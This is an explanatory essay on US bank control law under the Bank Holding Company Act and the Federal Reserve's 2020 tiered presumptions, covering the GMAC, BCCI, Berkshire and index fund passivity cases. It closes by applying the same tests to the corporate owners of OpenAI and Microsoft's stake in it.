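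Alder might not get a hearing, because it arguably has no factual dispute with the Board. It agrees that the contract is 6 percent of expenses and disagrees only about whether such a contract brings influence. If the Board refused a hearing, Alder could cite the Act, which requires an "opportunity for hearing" before any finding of controlling influence.

### Why investors avoid proceedings

Goodwin (2019), a law firm, calls such proceedings rare. Investors instead stay within the presumptions, which is sensible when fighting risks much more than complying. Alder can resolve the problem by giving up a little over $1.5 million a year in sales. If it fights and loses, it may have to give up those sales anyway or accept regulation as a bank holding company. By then it will also have paid months of legal fees and submitted a written description of its current and proposed ties with the bank.

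It would also have little idea how to win. According to a law firm's note on JD Supra, neither the rule nor the Board's explanation gives much guidance on how to rebut a presumption. The note suggests that investors might try more often now that they can trigger more presumptions. But they have as much reason to settle with the staff as they did before 2020.

As a result, part of the law is still hard to see. The 2020 rule published the limits, but when an investor phones the staff about an unusual veto, other investors may never hear the answer. The argument over "exercises" has lasted so long partly because final orders are rare, and a court can't review an order that the Board never had to issue.

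### Control without a voting stake

The tiers begin at 5 percent of the votes, but a company can run another company without owning any of it. The Board therefore presumes control from a management contract at any level of ownership. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this presumption applies to any agreement or understanding under which the investor directs or significantly influences the target's general management, overall operations or core business decisions. Examples include agreements under which the investor is the target's managing member, trustee or general partner. A general partner that supplied 1 percent of a partnership's money would be presumed to control the partnership because it runs the business.

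A limiting contractual right, by contrast, creates a presumption only if the investor also has 5 percent of the votes. The difference makes sense, because a company that decides what a bank will do has more power than one that can only veto the bank's decisions. The distinction is less clear in practice. If a bank must obtain an investor's approval for its lending policy every year, the investor has a veto, but it also has significant influence over a core policy. Nobody commented on this presumption in 2019, so the Board never had to explain how to distinguish a veto from management.

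The Board also presumes control when one company consolidates another, which means combining the other's assets, debts and income with its own in one set of accounts. US accounting rules generally require this for a majority-owned subsidiary, which already meets the 25 percent test. The presumption matters more for variable interest entities, where power comes from something other than votes.

For example, a bank might set up a company that borrows money to buy car loans. An outsider owns all the shares, but the bank chooses the loans and covers most of the losses. The bank would probably have to consolidate the company, because it directs the activities that matter most and bears much of the risk. The Board would then presume that the bank controls the company, even though the bank owns no shares.

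Commenters objected that accountants had written these standards for other purposes and could change them without the Board's agreement. The Board replied that a company that consolidates a variable interest entity must have substantial power to direct it, and that relying on existing accounts reduces the work for investors. The objection has some merit, since a private standard-setter could accidentally widen the reach of bank law, but the presumption is rebuttable, so the Board could correct for that in a particular case.

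Investment advisers have a separate rule because they ordinarily choose a fund's investments, and the management presumption would otherwise cover nearly every fund they advise. The Board presumes that an adviser controls a fund only if the adviser also holds at least 5 percent of any class of the fund's voting securities or at least 25 percent of its total equity. An adviser that organized and sponsored the fund is exempt for the first 12 months, when the fund may hold only the adviser's money.

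Suppose an adviser starts a fund with $20 million of its own, all in voting shares. Within a year, the fund must grow to more than $400 million, or the adviser must withdraw enough to bring its stake below 5 percent. Commenters asked for three years instead of one. They also asked for a 25 percent voting limit, citing a 1999 letter in which the Federal Reserve had allowed one bank holding company to keep that much of a fund. The Federal Reserve said the letter was an unusual case that depended on extra restrictions and on statutory provisions no longer in effect.

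### Below 10 percent, and from 10 to 25

The 2020 rule also presumes that an investor does not have control if it has less than 10 percent of every class of voting securities and triggers none of the presumptions of control. The Act's own presumption of noncontrol covers only investors below 5 percent. The Board extended it because, in its experience, an investor below 10 percent is unlikely to have a controlling influence without one of the listed ties.

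This protection is still incomplete. The Board can overcome the presumption with evidence, and a bank holding company that buys 5 percent or more of another company must make the same filings as before.

Some commenters wanted the presumption of noncontrol to cover every investor that triggers no presumption of control, whatever its voting stake. The Federal Reserve refused because this would go well beyond both the Act and the Board's own experience. So no presumption applies either way to an investor that has a voting stake of 10 to 25 percent and stays within every limit. Such an investor has only the Board's statement, in a footnote, that it "generally does not expect" to find control in such a case. *Passive-Aggressive*, the law firm Manatt's commentary on the 2019 proposal, points to several passages in which the Board reserved the right to decide each case on its facts.

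In practice, investors can probably rely on the footnote, since the Board would look unreasonable if it often ignored it. But the footnote states only an expectation, which an investor can't enforce. The Board had a decent reason not to go further, because a formal safe harbor up to 25 percent would require it to start by presuming that an investor just below several limits at once did not have control.

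### Selling shares does not always end control

A company that controls a bank can't always stop controlling it by selling down to 24.9 percent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Board presumes that control continues if two things are true:

- The company met the 25 percent test or the director-election test at any time in the past two years.
- It still has 15 percent or more of any class of voting securities.

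Suppose a company owns 40 percent of a bank and sells down to 16 percent. For the next two years, the Board presumes the company still controls the bank, even if it has no directors there and does no business with the bank. If the company sells down to 14.9 percent instead, only the ordinary tiers apply.

The reason is that influence can outlast the shares that created it. An owner that has controlled a company for years has usually chosen its managers, who may keep asking for the owner's opinion after it sells its shares. The Federal Reserve cites a 1943 appeals court decision on utility companies, which held that influence used for so long is "not severed instantaneously, sharply and completely".

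An exception applies when someone unaffiliated with the former controller holds at least half of every class of voting shares. A new majority owner can replace the old managers, so their loyalties matter less. This reasoning is sound, but the Board evidently accepted more complexity here than in the tiers. It refused a similar exemption there, partly because looking at other shareholders would make the rule too complex.

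The presumption also doesn't apply to a company whose control came only from a controlling influence. Such a company may have run the bank day to day, yet it doesn't have to wait two years or drop below 15 percent, as a company with 26 percent must even if it never spoke to management.

Before 2020 the Board was stricter, and generally required a former controller to cut its stake to less than 5 percent and keep any business with the company it had controlled minimal. The most prominent exception came during the financial crisis.

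### General Motors, Cerberus and GMAC

GMAC, a lender with $211 billion in assets, financed most purchases of General Motors (GM) cars. GM held 49 percent of GMAC's votes, and the investment firm Cerberus held 51 percent. Both owners had stayed outside the Act because GMAC's bank was an industrial loan company. In late 2008 GMAC applied to turn that company into a commercial bank and to become a bank holding company itself. Neither owner could meet the Act's limits on nonbank business, so neither could keep control.

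The Board approved the application on December 24, 2008, by four votes to one, with Governor Duke against. It waived public notice because of the emergency, according to the order printed in the Federal Reserve's *Legal Developments* (2009). In March 2009 the Board sent the two owners letters confirming that they would not have control if they made the following changes.

| | General Motors | Cerberus |
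|---|---|---|
| Votes before | 49% | 51% |
| Votes after | Under 10% held directly, the rest in a trust | 22.02% |
| Directors before | 4 | 5 |
| Directors after | None, but one nonvoting observer | 1 |
| Business with GMAC | Continues under looser contracts | No new business |

Both owners also promised to stay passive.

GM's trustee had to be independent, have sole power to vote and sell the shares, and dispose of them within three years of the order. The Act normally counts shares held in trust for a company as that company's own, so the arrangement worked only because the Board chose to treat these shares differently. In its letter to GM, the Federal Reserve (2009) said it had allowed such trusts before, as a temporary measure in extraordinary circumstances. It also kept GM subject to the caps on lending between banks and their affiliates until GM's total interest, including the shares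 in trust, fell below 10 percent.

GM also had power over GMAC because financing GM cars was about 80 percent of GMAC's business, and selling shares did little to change that. The Board had the two companies rewrite their contracts so that GMAC no longer had to lend to any particular customer, faced no penalty for missing lending targets and could do business with anyone. These terms removed GM's contractual means of pressure, but GMAC still had reason to care what GM wanted because it depended on GM cars for most of its business. Under the 2020 rule, a 9.9 percent stake combined with that much business would probably create a presumption of control, although GMAC could have argued that it earned the money from drivers and dealers, not from GM.

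Cerberus had to disperse its stake, so it gave shares to the investors who had put money into GMAC alongside it, 82 of them unaffiliated with Cerberus. None of them could hold more than 5 percent or have any agreement with Cerberus or one another about GMAC, and Cerberus could not advise them. Together they received about 29 percent of the votes, an average of roughly a third of a percent each. Holders that small can influence a company only if they vote together, which explains the ban on agreements. Still, these 82 investors had all chosen to invest alongside Cerberus, so they might well have voted with it unprompted.

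The order had capped Cerberus at 14.9 percent. Three months later, in its letter to Cerberus, the Federal Reserve (2009) accepted 22.02 percent. It reasoned that this was below 25 percent, that Cerberus would hold no nonvoting shares, and that the stake fitted the 2008 policy statement. It didn't explain why Cerberus needed the larger stake. Today the divestiture presumption would apply to Cerberus, because it had held a majority within the previous two years, was keeping more than 15 percent, and no unaffiliated owner had taken over the majority.

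The Board rightly called the circumstances unique, but the case is a fair example of how control questions are settled when a lot of money is at stake. The owners negotiated terms that let the Board say they lacked control, and at least one important number changed during the negotiation. Nobody contested a preliminary determination.

### BCCI and the limits of any definition

The Board could set those terms because GM and Cerberus told it what they owned. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) did not disclose its ownership of a US bank. BCCI was legally based in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands and had its headquarters in London, and no regulator supervised the whole group. The Federal Reserve (1991) set out in formal charges how BCCI had secretly taken over First American, the largest bank in Washington.

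In 1977 BCCI decided to buy First American's predecessor, Financial General Bankshares. By February 1978 it had bought almost 20 percent of the votes in the names of four clients, each with slightly less than 5 percent. A BCCI officer had telexed BCCI's founder, Agha Hasan Abedi, noting the need to keep every stake below 5 percent and asking for "two other names immediately".

The investors then formed a holding company, Credit and Commerce American Holdings (CCAH), and applied to the Board for approval. The Board dismissed their first application because the purchase would have violated Maryland law. In their second application, filed in 1980, they said they were using their own money and that BCCI would own no shares and make no loans for the purchase. At a hearing in April 1981, the largest investor, Kamal Adham, assured regulators that none of them would be "a cover for somebody else".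 The Board approved the application that August.

BCCI controlled at least 25 percent of CCAH when CCAH completed the purchase in April 1982, and about 60 percent by 1991. It usually lent a client the price of the shares and agreed privately that the client need not repay. The client signed blank transfer deeds and gave BCCI the power to vote or sell the shares. BCCI kept any profit, covered any loss and paid the client a fee. In December 1982, BCCI bought 15,050 shares from Adham for $27.1 million, left them registered in his name and recorded the price as a loan to him.

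The definition of control covered BCCI's stake. Shares held through nominees counted, as in *Interamericas*, so BCCI plainly met the 25 percent test, although its stake was zero according to the facts in the application.

The Board had suspected BCCI's role. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a 1992 Senate report by John Kerry and Hank Brown, found that in 1981 the Board had substantial circumstantial evidence of it but relied on the assurances of the investors and their lawyers, including former secretary of defense Clark Clifford. The Board had asked the CIA and the State Department about the investors, but not about BCCI. The Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, had information that BCCI used nominees elsewhere but failed to pass it on. The Board also accepted that BCCI could act as the investors' financial adviser, which gave BCCI an innocent explanation for almost any contact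 with the bank.

Kerry and Brown had mixed views on how much blame the Board deserved. They thought the Board would have found it essentially impossible to obtain proof of the nominee arrangements, since the documents were hidden abroad. But they also thought the investors' contradictory stories were reason enough to refuse permission. The second view seems right, because the investors were the ones applying and the Board could turn them down without first proving a conspiracy.

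The Federal Reserve did not act on later warnings for years. Tax investigators offered it four or five witnesses to the link between the banks in February 1989, according to sources quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1991). An official replied that the agency needed documents, and two weeks later the Federal Reserve let First American buy another bank in Florida. It opened a formal investigation in January 1991, after the Manhattan district attorney's office told it about huge undisclosed loans secured by First American's stock.

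That July the Board assessed a $200 million penalty against BCCI and related companies. The case of Ghaith Pharaon, a nominee who had bought a California bank for BCCI in 1985, took much longer. After a 19-day hearing, the Federal Reserve (1997) fined him $37 million and permanently banned him from US banking, 12 years after the purchase.

The tiers of the 2020 rule would not have caught BCCI any sooner, because their percentages can be applied only if someone reports who owns the shares. Loan records exposed BCCI, and a prosecutor obtained them before the bank regulator did.

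### The rule in late 2026

The ABA Banking Journal reported that, under the staff's answers to frequently asked questions (FAQs) on the 2020 rule, investors did not have to change older deals that rested on a reasonable reading of the Board's policy when they were made. The Federal Reserve had already said that it did not intend to reopen structures it had reviewed, unless they had changed materially. Two investors with identical stakes can therefore face different limits, depending on when they made their deals.

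Federal Reserve staff also publish general FAQs on the regulation that contains the control rule. These carry less authority than the rule. The Federal Reserve describes them as staff interpretations that, with some exceptions, the Board has not approved. The Board also publishes letters on individual cases. The 2025 letters include exemptions for two German investment companies and permission for one person to be a director of several Kansas banking companies.

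The rule itself appears unchanged. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* lists its key actions from November 26, 2025 to May 19, 2026, and none of them amends the control rule or proposes to. The banking agencies are also reviewing their regulations, as the law requires every ten years. They took comments at a public meeting in March 2026 on subjects including applications and rules of procedure, so investors have had a chance to ask for changes.

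The nearest proposal concerns Regulation O, which limits a bank's loans to its own directors, executives and large shareholders, and to companies they control. In 2026 the Board proposed to rewrite the regulation completely. Davis Polk notes that the draft includes a fix for groups of funds that hold bank shares as passive investors. The 2020 rule does not apply to Regulation O.

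## Promises to stay passive

GM and Cerberus both promised the Board that they would stay passive at GMAC. A regulator treats an investor as noncontrolling in return for such a promise, called a passivity commitment. Before the 2020 rule, the Board could ask for commitments from an investor taking 10 percent or more of a bank's votes, and in some cases 5 percent or more, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2019). These commitments were legally binding. By 2019 they had become "de rigueur" for investors seeking noncontrolling status, according to Manatt.

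### What the investor promises

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, publishes its own versions. The FDIC's *Passivity Agreement* (2019) with the fund manager Vanguard covered banks in which Vanguard's funds together held at least 10 but less than 15 percent of the votes. In that range, the FDIC applies the same presumption of control under the Change in Bank Control Act as the Board does. Vanguard promised not to do any of the following:

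- direct the bank's management or policies, or attempt to;
- put a representative on the board of directors, propose a candidate for it, or place anyone among the bank's officers, employees or agents;
- solicit proxies, which means asking other shareholders for authority to vote their shares;
- attempt to influence decisions on matters such as dividends, lending, prices, personnel, new products or mergers;
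- sell shares, or threaten to, in order to get the bank to do something.

These terms are much stricter than the 2020 rule is for an ordinary noncontrolling investor. Under that rule, an investor with 12 percent can have a director, campaign against a merger and threaten to sell. The commitments the Board itself obtained from investors were also sometimes looser than Vanguard's. Wolosky, Freedman and Berenblat (2019), lawyers who advise activist shareholders, describe terms that allowed an investor one director but barred it from soliciting proxies against management.

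The agreement also required Vanguard's funds, officers and directors together to hold less than 15 percent of any class of a bank's voting securities, and each fund to hold less than 10 percent. If one fund held 8 percent, another 5 percent and Vanguard's directors 1 percent, the total of 14 percent was allowed, but another 1 percent would have broken the agreement.

Vanguard's business with the bank had separate limits. Its deposits could not exceed 2 percent of the bank's total deposits or $500,000, whichever was greater. At a bank with $600 million in deposits, the cap was $12 million. Vanguard could sell its funds and related services to the bank at arm's length. It could also buy the bank's bonds in standardized offerings or from other investors, as long as its side held less than a quarter of the bank's outstanding debt securities.

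The most unusual term let Vanguard vote only its first 10 percent of a bank's shares as it liked. It had to use its best efforts to have any shares above that voted in the same proportions as all the others, which is called mirror voting. If it could not arrange this, it had to leave the excess shares unvoted.

Suppose a bank has 100 million shares, Vanguard's funds hold 14 million, and every holder votes on a merger. The other holders cast 40 million votes for it and 46 million against. Vanguard favors the merger, and the 10 million shares it can vote freely bring the count to 50 million for and 46 million against. Vanguard splits its other 4 million votes in the same ratio, about 2.1 million for and 1.9 million against. The merger passes with 52.1 percent, the same percentage as if Vanguard had not voted those 4 million shares. Mirror voting removed the influence of those shares, but Vanguard's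 free votes still decided the outcome.

If Vanguard broke a term, the FDIC could treat the breach as a violation of the Change in Bank Control Act. It could also enforce the agreement directly, because Vanguard consented to be an "institution affiliated party". This category covers people such as a bank's directors, employees and controlling shareholders, whom a bank regulator can fine or order to stop a practice. A truly passive shareholder would probably fall outside it, so the consent gave the FDIC a power it might otherwise have lacked.

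### The Board stops asking

When the Board published its tiered presumptions in 2020, it also said that it no longer intended to obtain the standard form of commitments in the ordinary course. It would still ask for commitments from groups of mutual funds under one manager, from employee stock ownership plans (which hold a company's shares for its workers), and in "special situations", which it did not define.

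The new presumptions cover most of what investors used to promise. Now that the limits on directors and business dealings are public, the Board gains little by having each investor promise to keep to them.

A presumption of control is harder to enforce than a binding commitment. An investor that breaks a commitment has committed a violation whether or not it controls the bank. If an investor only triggers a presumption, it has broken no promise, and the Board must still go through a proceeding to find control. The Board evidently thought the threat of a proceeding was enough for most investors, which is plausible since investors rarely risk one.

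Existing promises stayed in force. An investor with 12 percent of a bank with $200 million in revenue might have signed a commitment that limited its business with the bank to 2 percent of revenue, or $4 million a year. A new investor with the same stake faces no presumption of control until that business reaches $10 million a year. Some commenters wanted investors who had already signed commitments to be free to expand up to the new limits without asking. The Federal Reserve instead told those investors to request relief, and said it expected to be receptive "absent unusual circumstances". Arnold & Porter (2020) told its clients that they could make such requests.

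The Board gave no detailed reasons for the exceptions it kept, but the tiers fit fund managers and employee stock plans poorly. A fund manager may hold 12 percent of a bank through dozens of funds, each a separate legal entity with its own investors. The 2020 rule's presumption of noncontrol stops at 10 percent, so a manager above that level has no formal protection. With an employee stock plan, the company's own managers may be able to influence how the plan votes.

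### Berkshire Hathaway and Wells Fargo

Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, decided that the shares it wanted in Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, were not worth the promises. In mid-2016 its stake reached 10 percent, and it applied to the Federal Reserve for permission to keep the stake and buy more. Carrier Management (2016) quotes the application, which said Berkshire wanted the shares "for investment purposes" and had no particular purchase in mind.

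Fortune's *Warren Buffett Dumps Wells Fargo Stock After Sales Scandal Clawbacks* (2017) reported that Berkshire had withdrawn the application nine months later and was selling 9 million shares to stay under the threshold. Berkshire said in a statement, quoted in Business Insider's *Warren Buffett is dumping 9 million shares of Wells Fargo*, that after months of talks it had concluded that the commitments the Federal Reserve wanted "would materially restrict our commercial activity with Wells Fargo". The Fortune headline instead links the sale to the bank's scandal over accounts opened without customers' permission.

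So Berkshire could keep its business with Wells Fargo and nearly 10 percent of the votes, without the restrictions it had been discussing. This seems to have done little for the bank's independence. The few shares Berkshire sold carried little power, and it remained both a large shareholder and a business partner, which is the combination the commitments were supposed to prevent.

The 2020 rule would make the choice easier. For a bank with $80 billion in annual revenue, the 5 percent limit on business dealings at that stake is $4 billion a year, so Berkshire could still do a great deal of business with the bank on market terms. It would also remain subject to the Change in Bank Control Act, whose own presumption of control begins at 10 percent.

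The same problem arises when a company with large shareholders buys its first bank. SoFi, an online lender whose investors included the Japanese group SoftBank, applied to take over Golden Pacific Bancorp, a small bank holding company in Sacramento. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) approved the application that January, subject to the Board's power to examine SoFi and make it change or end some of its activities. Any company that controlled SoFi would have come under the same power, so a technology investor had a strong reason to accept almost any promise of passivity. SoFi requested confidential treatment for part of its application. Such treatment protects trade secrets, but it can also keep outsiders from learning what shareholders have promised and checking whether they keep their promises.

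### The fund managers

Berkshire could solve the problem by selling a few shares. An index fund can't easily do that, because it buys every company in an index, such as the 500 large companies in the S&P 500, roughly in proportion to each company's size. As savers put more money into such funds, the manager's percentage of every bank in the index rises. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Vanguard was at or near 9 percent of hundreds of US banks. American Banker's *FDIC, Vanguard reach agreement over large stakes in U.S. banks* reports that BlackRock and State Street, the other two of the three largest managers, own more than 10 percent of some banks.

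A fund manager could build one of these stakes past 10 percent of a bank without either the Board or the FDIC reviewing a notice. A bank's shares usually belong to a holding company that the Board supervises, so an investor that crosses 10 percent notifies the Board. The FDIC exempts the investor from filing a second notice if the Board reviews the first. Vedder Price's *FDIC Withdraws Proposed Rules Related to Change in Bank Control Act* (2025) explains that the exemption doesn't apply if the Board accepts a passivity commitment instead of a notice. The FDIC then has to decide whether to require its own notice, and in recent years it typically hasn't.

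In August 2024 the FDIC proposed to end the exemption. Steptoe, a law firm, quotes the agency's concern that large investors could have "an outsized influence over the management or policies of an institution". Separately, Jonathan McKernan, one of the FDIC's directors, pressed for better monitoring of the managers' promises. According to an FDIC memorandum, the agency relied mainly on the managers themselves to certify periodically that they had complied.

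Vanguard signed a new agreement on December 27, 2024. Banking Dive calls it stricter than the old one, and its monitoring terms clearly are. But a comparison with the FDIC's *Investor Passivity Agreement* (2024) shows that some limits on Vanguard's conduct became looser.

| Term | 2019 agreement | 2024 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | FDIC-supervised banks and parents where Vanguard held 10% to under 15% | Any FDIC-supervised bank or its parent |
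| Shares above 10% | Mirror voting or no vote | No special limit |
| Stakes of 15% in total, or 10% in one fund | Forbidden | Allowed after formal notice to the FDIC |
| Business with the bank | Caps on deposits and debt | Ordinary business on market terms |
| Filing shareholder proposals | No specific ban | Forbidden |
| Proof of compliance | Yearly certificate and list of banks | Certificate, list, minutes and audits |
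| How it ends | When Vanguard holds no securities in these banks | On 120 days' notice from either side |

The new agreement also expressly lets Vanguard vote and "engage with management or proxy proponents to evaluate proposals". At a bank where it holds 14 percent, it can now vote all 14 percent as it chooses. In the earlier merger example, the result would be 54 to 46 instead of 52.1 to 47.9.

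In exchange, the FDIC gets far more information. Vanguard must list every covered bank in which it has 9 percent or more, and report within 60 days of reaching 10 percent without filing a notice. Each year it must disclose any deviations from the agreement and any stewardship work (voting and contacts with companies) that it did with other managers through trade associations or similar bodies. It must take detailed minutes of every meeting with a bank's senior managers or directors, keep them for seven years, and hand them over on request. Its internal auditors check compliance every year, and an outside auditor does so every third year, starting in December 2027, three years after signing.

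John Bogle, Vanguard's founder, had recommended something similar. According to the Inquirer, he foresaw a reaction against the size of index funds and urged the company to disclose and audit its managers' contacts with corporate officers.

### BlackRock's objection and what came after

BlackRock opposed the FDIC's proposal in a comment letter, *Amendment to Regulations Implementing the Change in Bank Control Act* (2024). Fortune (2025) quotes BlackRock's argument that it already "complies fully" with a passivity agreement it had made with the Federal Reserve. In early December BlackRock offered the FDIC its own draft, which Banking Dive says left out the compliance measures Vanguard later accepted. The FDIC moved its deadline from January 10, 2025 to February 10, while BlackRock asked for March 31. On February 12, Johnson and Brush reported in *BlackRock hopes to end dispute with FDIC over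 bank stakes* (2025) that the two sides were still trying to settle.

BlackRock had a fair point about duplication, since two federal agencies would be checking much the same promise and shares. But its argument depends on the Federal Reserve checking its agreement with BlackRock at least as closely as the FDIC wanted to, and a statement that BlackRock complies with the agreement doesn't show how closely the Federal Reserve checks. State Street, the third large index manager, was not part of the dispute because it is a bank holding company.

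After the change of administration, the FDIC announced on March 3, 2025, that it was withdrawing the proposed rule (FDIC, 2025). According to Steptoe, the agency's reason was that many investors would have had to file duplicate notices. SIFMA (2025), whose asset management group represents fund managers, welcomed the decision and said the existing approach had "worked well".

The FDIC kept using agreements, however. In October 2025 it signed an *Investor Passivity Agreement* with the fund manager Janus Henderson, on almost the same terms as Vanguard's. Janus Henderson is known mainly for choosing its own investments instead of following an index. "Passive" in these agreements therefore describes how an investor behaves toward a bank, regardless of how it chose the bank's shares.

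The Board's 2026 proposal on Regulation O includes a fix for a related problem for passive fund groups. Regulation O limits a bank's loans to its insiders, who include shareholders with more than 10 percent of the votes. It can also presume that a company's largest shareholder controls the company if that shareholder's stake is above 10 percent. Suppose a manager's funds own 11 percent of a bank and 11 percent of an airline, and nobody owns more of the airline. The bank's loan to the airline could then count as a loan to an insider's company, even though the manager had nothing to do with it. The Federal Reserve (2026) extended the proposal's comment deadline to November 4.

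### Passive at every bank at once

The managers' critics start with how many votes the managers cast. An FDIC memorandum cites calculations by two law professors, Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst. They found that at the end of 2017, Vanguard cast an average of 11.1 percent of the votes at S&P 500 companies, BlackRock 8.7 percent and State Street 5.6 percent, for a total of 25.4 percent.

At a company with those averages, a proposal that all three support needs only 24.6 of the remaining 74.6 percentage points to reach half, or about a third of the other votes. If all three oppose it, it needs two-thirds. None of the three comes near the Act's 25 percent test alone, and voting alike without an agreement doesn't make them one investor. But bank managers who want to win a contested vote have good reason to care what the three think.

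Rohit Chopra, then a member of the FDIC's board of directors, objected to the label "passive" because under the 2020 rule and some existing agreements a manager could take a seat on a bank's board and still count as passive. That is a good objection to the word but a weaker one to the rule, which only tests whether the investor has control. A single director among twelve may be far from passive without coming close to running the bank.

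McKernan thought the managers' conduct was already a problem, and American Banker quotes him as saying that "a growing body of evidence" suggested index managers were not always passive. The FDIC's memorandum on monitoring likewise says that certain fund groups had shown they were willing to use their votes to drive change. This evidence is about fund groups in general and doesn't establish that any bank changed its lending because Vanguard or BlackRock wanted it to. But an agency that relied mostly on the managers' own certificates was unlikely to find such a case.

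The managers have a decent argument beyond their good intentions. An index fund owns competing banks, so it gains little if one takes customers from another. It has no candidate for chief executive and no business plan. Refusing to vote wouldn't make it neutral, because that would give more power to the shareholders most eager to steer the company. If the three managers abstained at the average company, a hedge fund's share of the votes cast would rise from 10 percent to 13.4 percent.

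A manager that owns a stake in every bank could still have influence that none of the control tests would catch. The Act and the 2020 rule apply to one target at a time, so a manager with 9 percent of each of 300 banks, no directors on their boards and little business with them triggers no presumption of control at any of them. Yet if it adopts a voting policy on, say, executive pay, all 300 banks have a reason to follow it. The manager probably doesn't control any bank, but calling it passive goes too far. Mirror voting, in which it votes all its shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders vote theirs, would come closest to passivity, but it would give those shareholders more power.

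### What a regulator has to be able to see

A promise to stay passive is of little use unless the regulator can find out when the investor breaks it, and some clauses are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether Vanguard has proposed a director, solicited proxies or filed a shareholder proposal, and US funds must publish how they voted. Examiners can check business dealings by asking the bank for invoices.

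The ban on trying to influence policy is much harder to check, because it depends on purpose. Suppose Vanguard's staff meet a bank's chief executive a month before the vote on directors and ask how the board oversees the bank's lending to oil companies. The agreement allows them to meet management to evaluate a proposal, but forbids them to try to influence lending. The chief executive may take the question as a warning and cut the loans, whatever the staff intended.

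Minutes help with this only if they are candid, and Vanguard writes them. In a statement that Markets Media published, McKernan said the FDIC would have to watch Vanguard's informal contacts with bank managers closely and test its compliance program. Because the FDIC already examines the banks it supervises, it could also ask a bank for its own notes of a meeting and compare them with Vanguard's. Few regulators of ordinary companies have that option. The FDIC could also check whether the bank's management changed its plans after the meeting.

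Some influence would still leave no record. A bank can read a manager's published voting policy and adjust to the manager's likely votes before anyone calls, without any breach of the agreement. A regulator could not forbid that without also forbidding shareholders to explain their votes. The regulator could instead limit the votes themselves, as the 2019 agreement did for shares above 10 percent, and check compliance by counting them. The 2024 agreement dropped that limit and added minutes and audits, which mostly help police the conduct that is hardest to prove.

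## Running the tests on the owners of frontier AI developers

The Bank Holding Company Act does not apply to AI developers, but running its tests on the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic shows how its definition of control would apply to them. The Board can demand contracts and ownership records from a bank's investors, while an outsider has to rely on what the companies publish. Anthropic published a good deal when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI had made no public filing of its own by the middle of that month, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), so some of the results for its investors depend on unknown facts.

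### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's business belongs to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, oversees the corporation. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the Foundation would have sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and could also remove them.

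The Foundation meets the director-election test because it chooses all the directors. It is a corporation, so it counts as a company under the Act, which has no general exemption for charities. It therefore has control without any ruling by the Federal Reserve Board.

The Foundation's share of the stock makes no difference to this result. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard 2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent at the restructuring. Microsoft's stake has since fallen to about 25 percent. If new share issues diluted the Foundation in the same proportion, it now has about 24 percent.

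The Foundation also has rights to obtain more shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that these rights were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, in addition to about $140.2 billion in equity. Look-through would count the shares behind the rights, but the number of shares can't be worked out from their value, so the Foundation's percentage under the bank rule is unknown.

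Legal control of this kind can fail in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then agreed to his return within five days, after most of the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The nonprofit would have had control under the Act throughout. Microsoft's power that week came largely from its willingness to hire OpenAI's staff, which none of the tests measures.

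### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft describes its holding in OpenAI as "an approximate 25% interest on an as-converted basis". That is close to the Act's 25 percent threshold, but the figure is too imprecise to show whether the holding reaches it.

The bank rule would also calculate the percentage differently. An as-converted figure normally treats all investors' convertible shares as already exchanged for common stock, but the rule's look-through does this only for the shares of the investor being tested. Suppose Microsoft has 24.6 of every 100 as-converted shares, and 2 of the other 75.4 are shares that other investors could obtain but haven't yet. The rule would exclude those 2, so Microsoft's stake would be 24.6/98, or 25.1 percent.

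A bigger uncertainty is whether Microsoft's shares carry votes. The result depends almost entirely on the votes attached to each class of OpenAI's stock, which are unknown. If only the Foundation can appoint directors, Microsoft presumably can't vote for them. Its stock would then be a voting security only if it let Microsoft vote on or direct OpenAI's operations or other significant policies.

| Microsoft's shares in OpenAI | 25 percent test | Tier | Result |
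|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, at least 25% of a class | Met | Not needed | Control without a ruling |
| Voting, 15% to just under 25% | Not met | 15% to under 25% | Presumption of control, because of business dealings |
| Nonvoting | Not met | None | No tiered presumption |

In the middle case, the presumption begins when Microsoft's business with OpenAI reaches 2 percent of OpenAI's annual revenues or expenses. OpenAI doesn't publish its expenses, but Microsoft's business with it is far over that limit. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including payments under their revenue-sharing arrangement. That would be less than 2 percent of OpenAI's expenses only if OpenAI spent more than $1.2 trillion a year. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of contracts for computing power for OpenAI in total, and most of them run for years.

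The dealings also matter to Microsoft, which earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of its revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). The Board's 2019 proposal would have counted the dealings' share of the investor's revenue, but the final rule doesn't. Leaving it out makes sense here, because a supplier that gets a ninth of its revenue from one customer has reason not to offend that customer.

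The contract right test is harder to run. Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, under which OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. That commitment isn't by itself a limiting contractual right, because OpenAI can still decide what to build and whom to sell it to, but a veto over new products or mergers would be. It is unknown whether the current agreement gives Microsoft any such right, but a single one would create a presumption of control if Microsoft has at least 5 percent of the votes.

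Microsoft's share of OpenAI's total equity is probably below one-third, the level at which the bank rule presumes control. Its 25 percent as-converted stake doesn't prove this, because the rule starts from OpenAI's balance sheet and Microsoft explains that its rights in a liquidation differ from its underlying ownership interest. For the presumption to apply, Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's book equity would have to be at least a third larger than its as-converted stake.

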